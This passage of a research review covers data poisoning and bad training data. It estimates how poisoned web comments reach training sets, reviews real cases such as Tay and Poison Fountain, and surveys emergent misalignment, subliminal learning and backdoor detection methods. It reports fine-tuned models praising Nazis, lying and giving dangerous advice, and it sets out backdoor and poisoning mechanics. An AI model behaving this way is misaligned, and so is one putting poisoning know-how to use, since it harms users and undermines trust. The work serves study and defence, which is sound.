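The first is the share of pages with comments, from a scan of about 182,000 pages. The second is the share of planted comments that survived text extraction, which was 71.9%. To measure it, the researchers replaced real comments in archived pages with planted ones of about 38 words, and posted nothing on live sites. The third is the share of pages with surviving comments that passed the filters of Dolma 3, an open training collection. General rules on features such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of these pages, the language filter let through 40.4% of those, and the quality filter let through 47.1% of the pages that were left.

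Poisoned comments therefore fail to reach the training set mostly because few pages have comments and the filters reject most pages, poisoned or not. Pages with their original comments survived only slightly more often, at 7.2%. The researchers also had a language model rewrite the comments repeatedly using feedback from the filters, but survival didn't rise significantly. This makes sense if the filters judge the whole page, since a comment is only a small part of it. A comment that is already on a page has about a 4% chance of reaching the training set.

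The estimate of 0.13% is probably too high. It assumes that strangers can post on every page with comments, but the researchers found that fewer than a quarter of such pages had a form anyone could use without an account. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to about 0.03%, before accounting for moderators and spam protection. At these rates, an attacker would need to try between about 190,000 and 820,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 documents through. That is a lot of work, but an organised campaign could do it.

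The researchers compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of pages before filtering and the second is a share of the documents left after it.

Advertisements also put outsiders' words on other people's pages, but they turned out not to be a workable way to get text into training data. None of the more than one million advertising slots in Common Crawl contained a text advertisement, and 92.9% were empty because an advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared, but in sealed frames that text extraction can't read.

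Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Only 1.2% of planted strings of random characters and 6.7% of trigger phrases survived the rewriting. But 65.3% of plain claims that one company was better than another survived, presumably because a good paraphrase should keep what a text claims. So rewriting may defend fairly well against crude backdoors but poorly against propaganda.

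Planted text that reaches the training set may still have little effect on the finished model. The same study planted preferences, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models of five sizes. These preferences faded when the researchers tuned the models on clean examples of following instructions, and they faded most in the larger models. The table shows how often the smallest and largest models preferred the name that the planted text favoured.

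| Poison, share of tokens | 65 million parameters | After tuning | 1.3 billion parameters | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 56.5% | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 64.8% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 73.9% | 63.9% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Before tuning, the larger model was more sensitive than the smaller one to very small amounts of poison. After tuning, it was only 2 or 3 points above its clean counterpart at every share of poison. With 20 test questions for each pair of names, differences that small may be due to chance.

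A short comment is a small fraction of the page it sits on, so comments on 0.13% of pages would make up less than 0.13% of tokens. The largest model in the experiments had 1.3 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether tuning would remove this kind of preference from a much larger one.

### The record outside the laboratory

Reports of real-world poisoning often conflate three claims: that someone tried to corrupt a model, that the bad data entered its training set, and that the data changed the model. Many chatbots also search the web while composing an answer, so a false page can make the answer wrong without changing the model. That problem goes away if the search stops finding the page.

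A practice that Microsoft calls AI recommendation poisoning is also confused with the poisoning of training data. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (2026) reports that over 60 days Microsoft found 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies, meant to make AI assistants treat a brand as a trusted source. These prompts target the notes an assistant keeps about its user and don't change the training data.

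The best-known case is probably Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and took down within a day because it was posting racist abuse. Peter Lee of Microsoft, in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness in the system. The intent and the harm are clear, but the role of training data is not. Some of the abuse required no learning, because users had found that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to. Microsoft never published how much of the rest came from training on users' messages, so Tay is weaker evidence about bad training data than its fame suggests.

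Spam filters use people's reports as training labels, so spammers can feed them false labels directly. Elie Bursztein of Google wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that spammers had made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter within a few months by reporting large numbers of their own messages as legitimate. Google didn't publish how far the filter moved, if it moved at all. The effect could have been serious in principle. In a laboratory test ten years earlier, Blaine Nelson and colleagues made SpamBayes, an open-source filter, practically unusable by controlling 1% of its training messages.

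The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Russian websites that republish propaganda in many languages. According to ExecutiveGov, a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described the network as a coordinated attempt to manipulate AI models, and follow-up research by the Atlantic Council found that popular chatbots cite its sites. Chatbots usually find the pages they cite through search, so these citations are weak evidence that the network's pages were used in training, though crawlers have very likely saved some of them.

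Estimates of the effect on chatbots' answers differ widely. The company NewsGuard reported in 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), found that chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%, mostly on narrow questions that few other sources cover. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Neither audit separates the effect of training data from the effect of search results. Asking the same models the same questions with search switched off would be a simple first step.

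Artists use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures slightly so that image generators learn the wrong thing from them. In its developers' tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt what the generator Stable Diffusion XL produced for a chosen prompt. The tool was downloaded 250,000 times within five days of its release in January 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many altered pictures ended up in training sets. Zhang and colleagues cite later studies in which protections of this kind weakened once developers adapted their training or simply upscaled the pictures first. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* also points out that AI companies filter and review their data. No one has publicly measured an effect on any commercial image generator.

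The campaign behind Poison Fountain asks website owners to direct AI crawlers to the service's corrupted text. It drew press coverage in January 2026, though Zhang and colleagues date the tool to December 2025. According to Futurism, an anonymous source said that the people behind it work for major US AI companies. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, research on how little poison an attack needs inspired the project.

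Poison Fountain's reach so far looks very small. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026 and found 14 Poison Fountain documents, all from the developer's site. The one independent installation they could identify didn't appear in the archive. Other crawlers, including those of AI companies, may have collected more, but their operators don't publish what they save. Poison Fountain's code easily passes a filter used on public code repositories, but someone would first have to upload the code to one.

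Nobody has trained a model on this material to measure its effect. The 250-document result is a poor guide to that effect, because those documents all taught the model the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain generates new errors for every request, so unless many of them happen to be similar, they should act more like random label errors.

Zhang and colleagues could trace only one output of such a tool into a published training set. It was a page from Nepenthes, a trap that wastes crawlers' time with endless pages of nonsense, and they found it among 443 million documents in FineWeb. One sentence on the page is about the Red Sox playing the Dutch, and FineWeb's language filter classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence.

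None of these cases shows that deliberately poisoned training data changed a commercial language model. This is only modestly reassuring, because companies rarely publish their training data and a working backdoor is hard to notice. There is much better evidence of harm from ordinary mistakes, such as the human errors in the BIRD database queries.

### What developers have to do

The European Union's AI Act regulates training data most directly for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, decide on credit or form part of a medical device. Article 10 requires their training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. In effect, developers have a legal duty to meet two assumptions of learning theory, that labels are correct and that training data come from the same distribution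 as the data the system will process in use. Developers must also examine the data for biases and keep track of their origin, labelling and cleaning.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It explicitly calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and of pretrained components that a developer takes from someone else. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become new training data.

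Neither article applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them shortly before that date, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Neither article covers a general-purpose chatbot unless it becomes part of a high-risk system, though its developer must publish a summary of the content used to train it.

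The main US federal document on bad training data is *AI Data Security*, voluntary guidance that the cybersecurity agency CISA issued in May 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It lists poisoned data, insecure data suppliers and gradual drift in the data as separate risks. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, it advises checking where data come from during collection and running quality controls. It also recommends hashes like those Carlini and colleagues proposed. A hash would reveal that a picture had changed since it was listed, but Poison Fountain's programs would pass the same check because they were wrong from the start.

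## Can narrow bad data change a model's behaviour in general?

In most of the cases so far, bad data made a system worse at the subject the data covered. Users who reported newsletters as spam made a filter worse at classifying newsletters, and wrong answer keys in mathematics made a model worse at mathematics. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a much broader effect, which they named emergent misalignment. A language model trained on bad examples in one narrow subject began to behave harmfully in many others.

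The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" About 20% of its answers were misaligned. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the original study, reports that the share rose to 65% when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble a coding task.

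Two control data sets help narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on either set didn't become broadly misaligned. The second control matters more, because those models learned to write the same flawed code. Betley and colleagues suggested that flawed code implies bad intentions only when the user hasn't asked for it.

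The percentages depend on how researchers score the answers. A second language model usually rates each answer for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but its alignment score falls below a cut-off. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless data in which the assistant has unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A rate of a few per cent may therefore be weak evidence of misalignment, and rates from different studies aren't comparable. A rate of 20% is stronger evidence when the controls stay near zero.

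### How much bad data it takes

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) repeated the experiment with bad advice on health, law, car repair and other subjects. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions on each subject, and for each question it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on any of the sets of wrong answers caused broad misalignment. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than the obviously wrong ones, perhaps because models trained on absurd advice gave more absurd answers, which the judge counted as incoherent.

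The researchers then mixed correct and wrong answers while keeping the total at 6,000. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers (1,500) were wrong. With insecure code, it took 75% (4,500). A feature inside the model that they had linked to misalignment became more active when 5% of either data set was bad, although the model's answers showed no misalignment at that level.

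Some bad answers affect a model more than others, which these thresholds don't account for. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. They used the formula for a planted example's effect on a chosen output, with misaligned answers as the output. They ranked 5,900 examples of bad advice by this estimate and trained new models on different selections.

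Training on a selected 5% of the examples, about 295, produced up to 60% misaligned answers, while training on another 5% produced 20%. Both groups consisted entirely of bad advice. The result shows that about 300 examples are enough to cause misalignment when the training data contains no good answers, and that the choice of examples can triple the effect. It doesn't show that a 5% share of bad data is enough in an otherwise good data set.

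Removing examples gave similar results. A model trained on all the bad career advice gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the data barely changed this rate, removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The less influential examples seem to dilute the effect of the more influential ones, even though they are also bad advice and cause misalignment when a model is trained on them alone.

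Part of the difference arises because the least influential examples are less effective at teaching the model to give bad advice. After training on the least influential 20%, the model gave bad advice on the training subject slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on everything. Paulo and colleagues could not otherwise explain what makes an example influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to have higher estimated influence, but choosing examples by those properties worked less well than choosing them by the estimates themselves.

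The ranking also depends on the model. Rankings from two training runs of the same model were similar, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. OpenAI's thresholds of 25% and 75% come from GPT-4o and those particular data sets, so they may not hold for others.

### One character or many separate errors?

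Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to what a model learns in pretraining. Web text contains many kinds of speaker, including careful doctors, con men and sarcastic villains, and a model predicts text better if it can tell which kind is speaking. Fine-tuning on bad advice could teach the model thousands of separate errors, but it could also make the model write more like a speaker who gives bad advice, which lowers the training loss on every example at once. That speaker, or persona, also has views on other subjects, such as women, money and world domination, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

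Training might favour the persona because the bad answers all push the model towards it, so their effects add up, while the effects specific to each error mostly cancel. An attacker's well-chosen examples do more than random errors for the same reason. The controls are also consistent with this explanation, since a teacher's request for flawed code provides an innocent reason for writing it.

The researchers looked for such a persona with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked the 1,000 of GPT-4o's 2.1 million features whose activity rose most after training on bad data, and tested each by adding it to the model's activity. The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona".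 Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Several of the other strong features were related to sarcasm.

These tests are better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed too. Further support comes from reinforcement learning, where OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini also became broadly misaligned when a grader rewarded it for wrong answers. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so the model was probably already capable of most of the behaviour. The written reasoning of some of these models mentioned a "bad boy persona".

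Anna Soligo and colleagues tested more directly whether training favours a general solution in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). They could train a model to give bad advice on one subject and behave normally elsewhere, but only by adding a penalty for departing from the original model. Ordinary training tends not to produce this narrow solution.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They measured how far the original model's internal activity on each of 822 test prompts was from its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data set. If the model had taken on an evil character, its answers should be harmful whatever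 the distance. When the researchers instructed a model to play such a character, distance made no difference. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activity before fine-tuning predicts which questions will draw misaligned answers afterwards.

The format of the data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as program code and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Format changes like these lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

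They also challenged an earlier finding that different bad data sets shift a model's internal activity in nearly the same direction. In the model Olmo, the directions for bad medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

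This is strong evidence against the idea that every bad data set flips a single evil switch. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a model learns a broad tendency instead of separate errors, because a broad tendency can still fade as prompts become less like the training data. The original study had already found more misaligned answers when questions resembled coding tasks. Wang and colleagues themselves found that different data sets activated different mixtures of features, and that the mixture for insecure code was the most unusual. For three of the four data sets Li and colleagues used, the prompts closest to the training data were also the most open-ended, which left more room for a harmful answer. That could explain part of the correlation, though not for insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that why narrow data generalise so broadly "remains contested",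 which seems right.

### What good data repairs and what it hides

The effect looks easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on good health advice, which is unrelated to programming, worked almost as well, with 0.5% of answers misaligned. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so the advice had reduced its general misalignment more than its tendency to write insecure code.

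The length of the answers may complicate OpenAI's result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. Training on 40 good examples seemed to realign the model and protect it against the second round of bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent protection disappeared and the model became misaligned again. They conclude that much of the rapid recovery came from the difference in length. Their main experiments cover one model and one subject, so they don't overturn OpenAI's result, but that experiment would be worth repeating with matched lengths.

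More seriously, a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave in contexts that resemble the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Adding "in the maritime industry" to a question about how to make a quick buck raised the rate from zero to 4.3%.

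The researchers then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. In the test with a coding cue, they asked the same questions but instructed the model to put its answer inside a Python template.

| Misaligned answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No cue, up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| Coding cue, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Coding cue, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

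Even when only 5% of the data was insecure code, the model showed some misalignment when the cue was present. In OpenAI's mixtures, insecure code had no visible effect until it made up most of the data, but those tests used ordinary questions without a cue and could have missed this kind of misalignment. The kind of good data probably matters too. OpenAI mixed in secure answers to similar coding requests, whereas the conversations in this experiment closely resemble the test questions and so teach the model directly how to answer them.

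Conditional misalignment works much like an unintended backdoor. Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can strengthen a backdoor by showing the model how to behave when the trigger is absent. Here, the good conversations teach the model to behave well in conversation without showing it how to behave inside a code template.

Training on good data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, the misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers close to 0% of the time without the cue and 0.41% of the time with it. The rate with the cue was about ten times as high, but still low enough that a developer might reasonably call the model repaired for most purposes. However, a developer can't measure that rate without knowing the cue.

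The original control with the security class is less clean than it seemed. When the test questions also mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose, GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

Inoculation prompting, a way of preventing the effect, has a similar weakness. During training, developers add an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leave it out when people use the model. Anthropic has reported that a version of this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own reinforcement learning. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompting suppressed misalignment on the standard questions, but harmless instructions such as "You are a direct, honest assistant" could bring it back. Training GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself, which is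 closer to Anthropic's method, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Unlike the earlier examples, the training data in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, looks harmless to a person reading it. The researchers told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They used a program to discard every answer that contained anything but numbers, and trained a second copy, the student, on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often than before. Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

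Cloud and colleagues explain this by the starting point that the two models share. In its simplest form, the argument begins with a teacher whose weights have moved from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ, where Δ includes whatever made it love cats. If the matrix S gives the change in the model's outputs per unit change in its weights, the teacher's outputs on the number prompts have shifted by about SΔ. The student starts at θ₀ and learns to imitate those outputs. With squared error as the loss and a learning rate r, its first step is

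step ≈ r SᵀSΔ

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δ · step ≈ r |SΔ|²

which is never negative. Whatever the prompts are about, imitating the teacher moves the student's weights partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it. If the student starts from different weights, S and Δ belong to different networks and the guarantee is gone. The argument covers only small steps and doesn't say how strongly any one trait will pass. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, so for a teacher that merely follows an instruction it is at best an analogy.

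Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transfer between models doesn't require a shared starting point, though one helps a great deal. Cloud and colleagues had earlier found no transfer between models with different starting points, which suggested that a shared one was necessary. Tang and colleagues trained small student models on number lists from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and compared them with controls trained on neutral lists. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and the typical rise in the probability of naming the animal in those cases.

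| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The cross-model effects are small, and the strongest often required so much training that the student became worse at ordinary text. But the advantage of a shared starting point largely disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities, a common way of training a small model from a larger one. These probabilities contain more information than a finished list of numbers, because the teacher may give "bear" a slightly raised probability even where it would never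 write the word.

Part of the signal in the number lists is also fairly simple. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training lists at random, keeping only how often the teacher started a list with each number. In one family of models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, so the teacher's preference had changed which numbers it favoured. In another family, only 5% to 36% remained, so most of the signal there must lie in how the numbers follow one another.

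It is less clear how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on a form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with an intermediate number of additional weights and vanished when they trained the whole network. But the title is overstated, because Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all of a very small network.

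The evidence that the effect is fragile is stronger. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on lists generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's standard opening instruction. When the test included the same instruction, the trained model mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers. Without the instruction, it did so in about 13%, not far above the 8.9% for a model without this training. As with conditional misalignment, the trait appeared mainly in a context that matched the training data.

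## Can bad examples be found before training?

A developer who could find the bad examples before training would leave them out. A filter for finding them can be judged by its recall, which is the share of bad examples it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of good examples it flags. Neither means much alone, since a filter that flags everything has perfect recall but also flags every good example.

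### Comparing labels with predictions

In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) describe a way to find labels that differ from a model's confident predictions. The model must not have been trained on the examples being checked, because a flexible network can memorise a wrong label and then predict it. They therefore split the data into four parts and check each part with a model trained on the other three.

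Suppose a developer has 4,000 e-mails, 1,000 labelled as spam and 3,000 labelled as legitimate, and has obtained a spam probability for each in this way. The developer then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class on messages labelled with it. If the thresholds are 0.8 for spam and 0.9 for legitimate mail, a message counts as confident spam if its spam probability is at least 0.8, and as confidently legitimate if its spam probability is at most 0.1. A message at 0.6 meets neither threshold and is not counted.

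| | Confident spam | Confidently legitimate | Messages counted | All messages with this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as spam | 540 | 60 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Labelled as legitimate | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

Only 600 of the 1,000 messages labelled as spam reached a threshold, so the method multiplies that row by 1,000/600, which gives an estimated 900 correct labels and 100 wrong ones. It multiplies the second row by 3,000/2,000, which gives an estimated 2,940 correct labels and 60 wrong ones. The estimated total is 160 wrong labels, or 4% of the data. The developer can then remove the 100 messages that were in the two error cells before scaling, or rank all 4,000 by how much higher the model scores the other label and remove the top 160.

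Separate thresholds help when the model tends to give one class lower probabilities. If spam is rare and the model gives messages labelled as spam an average spam probability of only 0.4, a message labelled as legitimate with a spam probability of 0.45 counts as a probable error, even though the model gives it a 0.55 probability of being legitimate.

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, it finds all the wrong labels and flags no correct ones. The model's probabilities can be somewhat off, provided that they stay on the right side of the thresholds and that correct labelling is common enough. The assumption fails for newsletters. If users report most of them as spam, the model predicts the wrong labels too, and the method may flag the few correct ones.

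### An audit of ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag possible label errors in the test portions of ten well-known data sets, or in all the data where a set had no separate test portion. They showed flagged items to five paid online workers each, and counted an item as an error if fewer than three agreed with its label.

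| Data set | Content | Flagged | Checked | Confirmed as errors | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 275 | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 2,235 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 2,360 | 2,360 | 458 | 19% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 6,825,383 | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% |
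| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 93 | 82 | 88% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 533,249 | 1,000 | 732 | 73% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 307 | 275 | 90% |

On average, people confirmed 51% of the flagged items as errors, and the confirmed errors imply an error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten sets. The share confirmed varied widely between sets. In MNIST, only 15 of the 100 flagged digits were bad, so deleting them all without checking would have removed 85 good ones.

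"Error" is also a loose term here. Workers mostly preferred a different label for only 1,428 of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet. In another 597 cases the picture matched both labels, and in most of the rest the workers either couldn't agree or thought neither label fitted.

The audit also missed many errors. Experts later reviewed about 1,900 ImageNet pictures and found errors in 41% of the flagged ones and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since about 89% of ImageNet's pictures were unflagged, the true error rate is closer to 20% than to 6%, and the audit flagged only about a quarter of the errors. That share rises to about 40% if a label counts as an error only when another is clearly better. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) likewise found that the errors flagged by confident learning on CIFAR-10 were a poor match for those that people recognised.

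A better model isn't necessarily better at finding bad examples. When Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 networks only on the ImageNet pictures whose labels had a clear correction, NASNet, a large network, came first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Large networks seem to learn the labellers' systematic mistakes. The way the pictures were selected may exaggerate the reversal, though, because it relied on a network from the same family as ResNet-18.

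### A direction in which one class varies too much

Confident learning can easily miss a backdoor. If an attacker has labelled stickered stop signs as speed limit signs, each of the four parts of the data will contain some of those pictures. A model trained on three parts learns the trigger and confidently predicts the same wrong labels in the fourth.

In 2018 Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Mądry proposed a method for such cases, called spectral signatures. The developer first trains a network on the suspect data. For every picture in one class, the developer records the numbers that a late layer of the network produces, subtracts the class average, and finds the direction in which these lists of numbers vary most. The developer then removes the pictures that lie farthest out along that direction and trains a new network on the rest.

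The reasoning is that a poisoned class consists of two groups. Suppose a share ε of the class is poisoned, the network represents the poisoned pictures at a distance D from the others, and both groups have variance s² along the line between them. The variance of the whole class along that line is then

s² + ε(1−ε)D²

With s = 1, D = 6 and 5% poison, the variance along the line joining the groups is 2.7. If the variance is about 1 in every other direction, this line stands out, and the poisoned pictures score about 30 times as high as the rest on average. With D = 2 the variance is only 1.19, which natural differences such as day and night could easily exceed. The same problem arises with D = 6 if only 0.1% of the class is poisoned, because the variance is then 1.04.

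The method works only if the poisoned examples are well separated from clean ones inside the network and common enough within their class. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues note in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that such defences work against many attacks, but that attackers who know about them have designed poison that avoids this separation.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

Language models add a further difficulty because their training examples don't come in a few classes. According to *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), methods like spectral signatures suit poisoned examples that share a target label and form a cluster, but insecure code that causes emergent misalignment has no trigger and affects behaviour on subjects far from coding.

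Data attribution starts from the unwanted behaviour instead. By the approximation for small amounts of bad data, an example with pull g changes a chosen output by an amount that depends on H⁻¹g, where H is the curvature of the clean loss. Reddy and colleagues leave out H and compute

score = g · g_bad

where g_bad is the pull that the unwanted answer would exert if the model trained on it directly. An example scores highly if it pushes the model the same way as the bad answer would. They argue that the curvature isn't needed just to rank examples. It can affect the ranking, however, because it gives more weight to examples about rare subjects, so the shortcut may lose something.

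The method also saves a lot of computing, because the researchers follow the pull through only the last four blocks of the network and store a heavily compressed version of it. This let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors.

Researchers tested two models that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. They scored each training example by how closely its pull on the model matched that of the model's own harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% in a Qwen model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

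The researchers don't report recall or false-alarm rates for this test, but both can be roughly estimated. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, 86.5% corresponds to catching about 47% of the insecure examples at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and only about 6% at a rate of 0.1%. For the Qwen model, recall at a 5% false-alarm rate would be about 10%. The models had already trained on the insecure code, so the test is closer to explaining a known fault than to screening new data.

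A second experiment did screen data before training. Reddy and colleagues scored every example in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection, against 43,469 unsafe answers from another data set, removed the 20% with the highest scores, and trained three small models on the rest. For comparison, they had a language model grade the safety of every example from 0 to 5 and removed the 20% it graded least safe. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the trained models answered under an automated attack designed to get past their refusals.

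| Model | All data | After the language-model judge | After gradient filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo, 1 billion | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The judge made almost no difference. This is some evidence that the examples that weaken a model's refusals don't look harmful to a reader. Among the mathematics examples, for instance, gradient filtering was more likely to remove those containing error messages from failed programs, though the researchers stress that they haven't shown that these weaken refusals. Recall can't be calculated because nobody knows which of the roughly 188,000 removed examples were really harmful. The filtered models still answered 30% to 41% of the harmful requests.

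A language-model judge can find a bad example only if the fault is visible in that example alone. That is a reasonable expectation for a wrong sum or an abusive reply, but the method is hopeless for number lists that transmit a preference for wolves. Models were unreliable judges even of the plain errors in Poison Fountain's output.

### Poisoned pictures and captions

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive recent filtering results, on datasets of images paired with text. The method assumes that a small set of poisoned examples can change a model only if they all push it in the same direction, and that this leaves a pattern in the dataset as a whole, even if each example looks normal.

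TraceGuard uses a CLIP model to find each picture's ten most similar pictures and each text's ten most similar texts. It then computes six measures, including whether pairs with similar pictures also have similar texts and how often a phrase recurs across the collection. The program ranks all examples on these measures and looks for a group that comes near the top of several rankings. It refines the group, for instance by adding other examples with the same unusual phrase, and then removes the group from the data. The method does not require knowing how much poison there is.

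The researchers tested it on 19 poisoned data sets, each made with a different attack, alongside other filters.

| Filter | Mean recall | Mean false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of picture and text | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| Vision-language model as judge | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| Unusual density of neighbouring examples | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |

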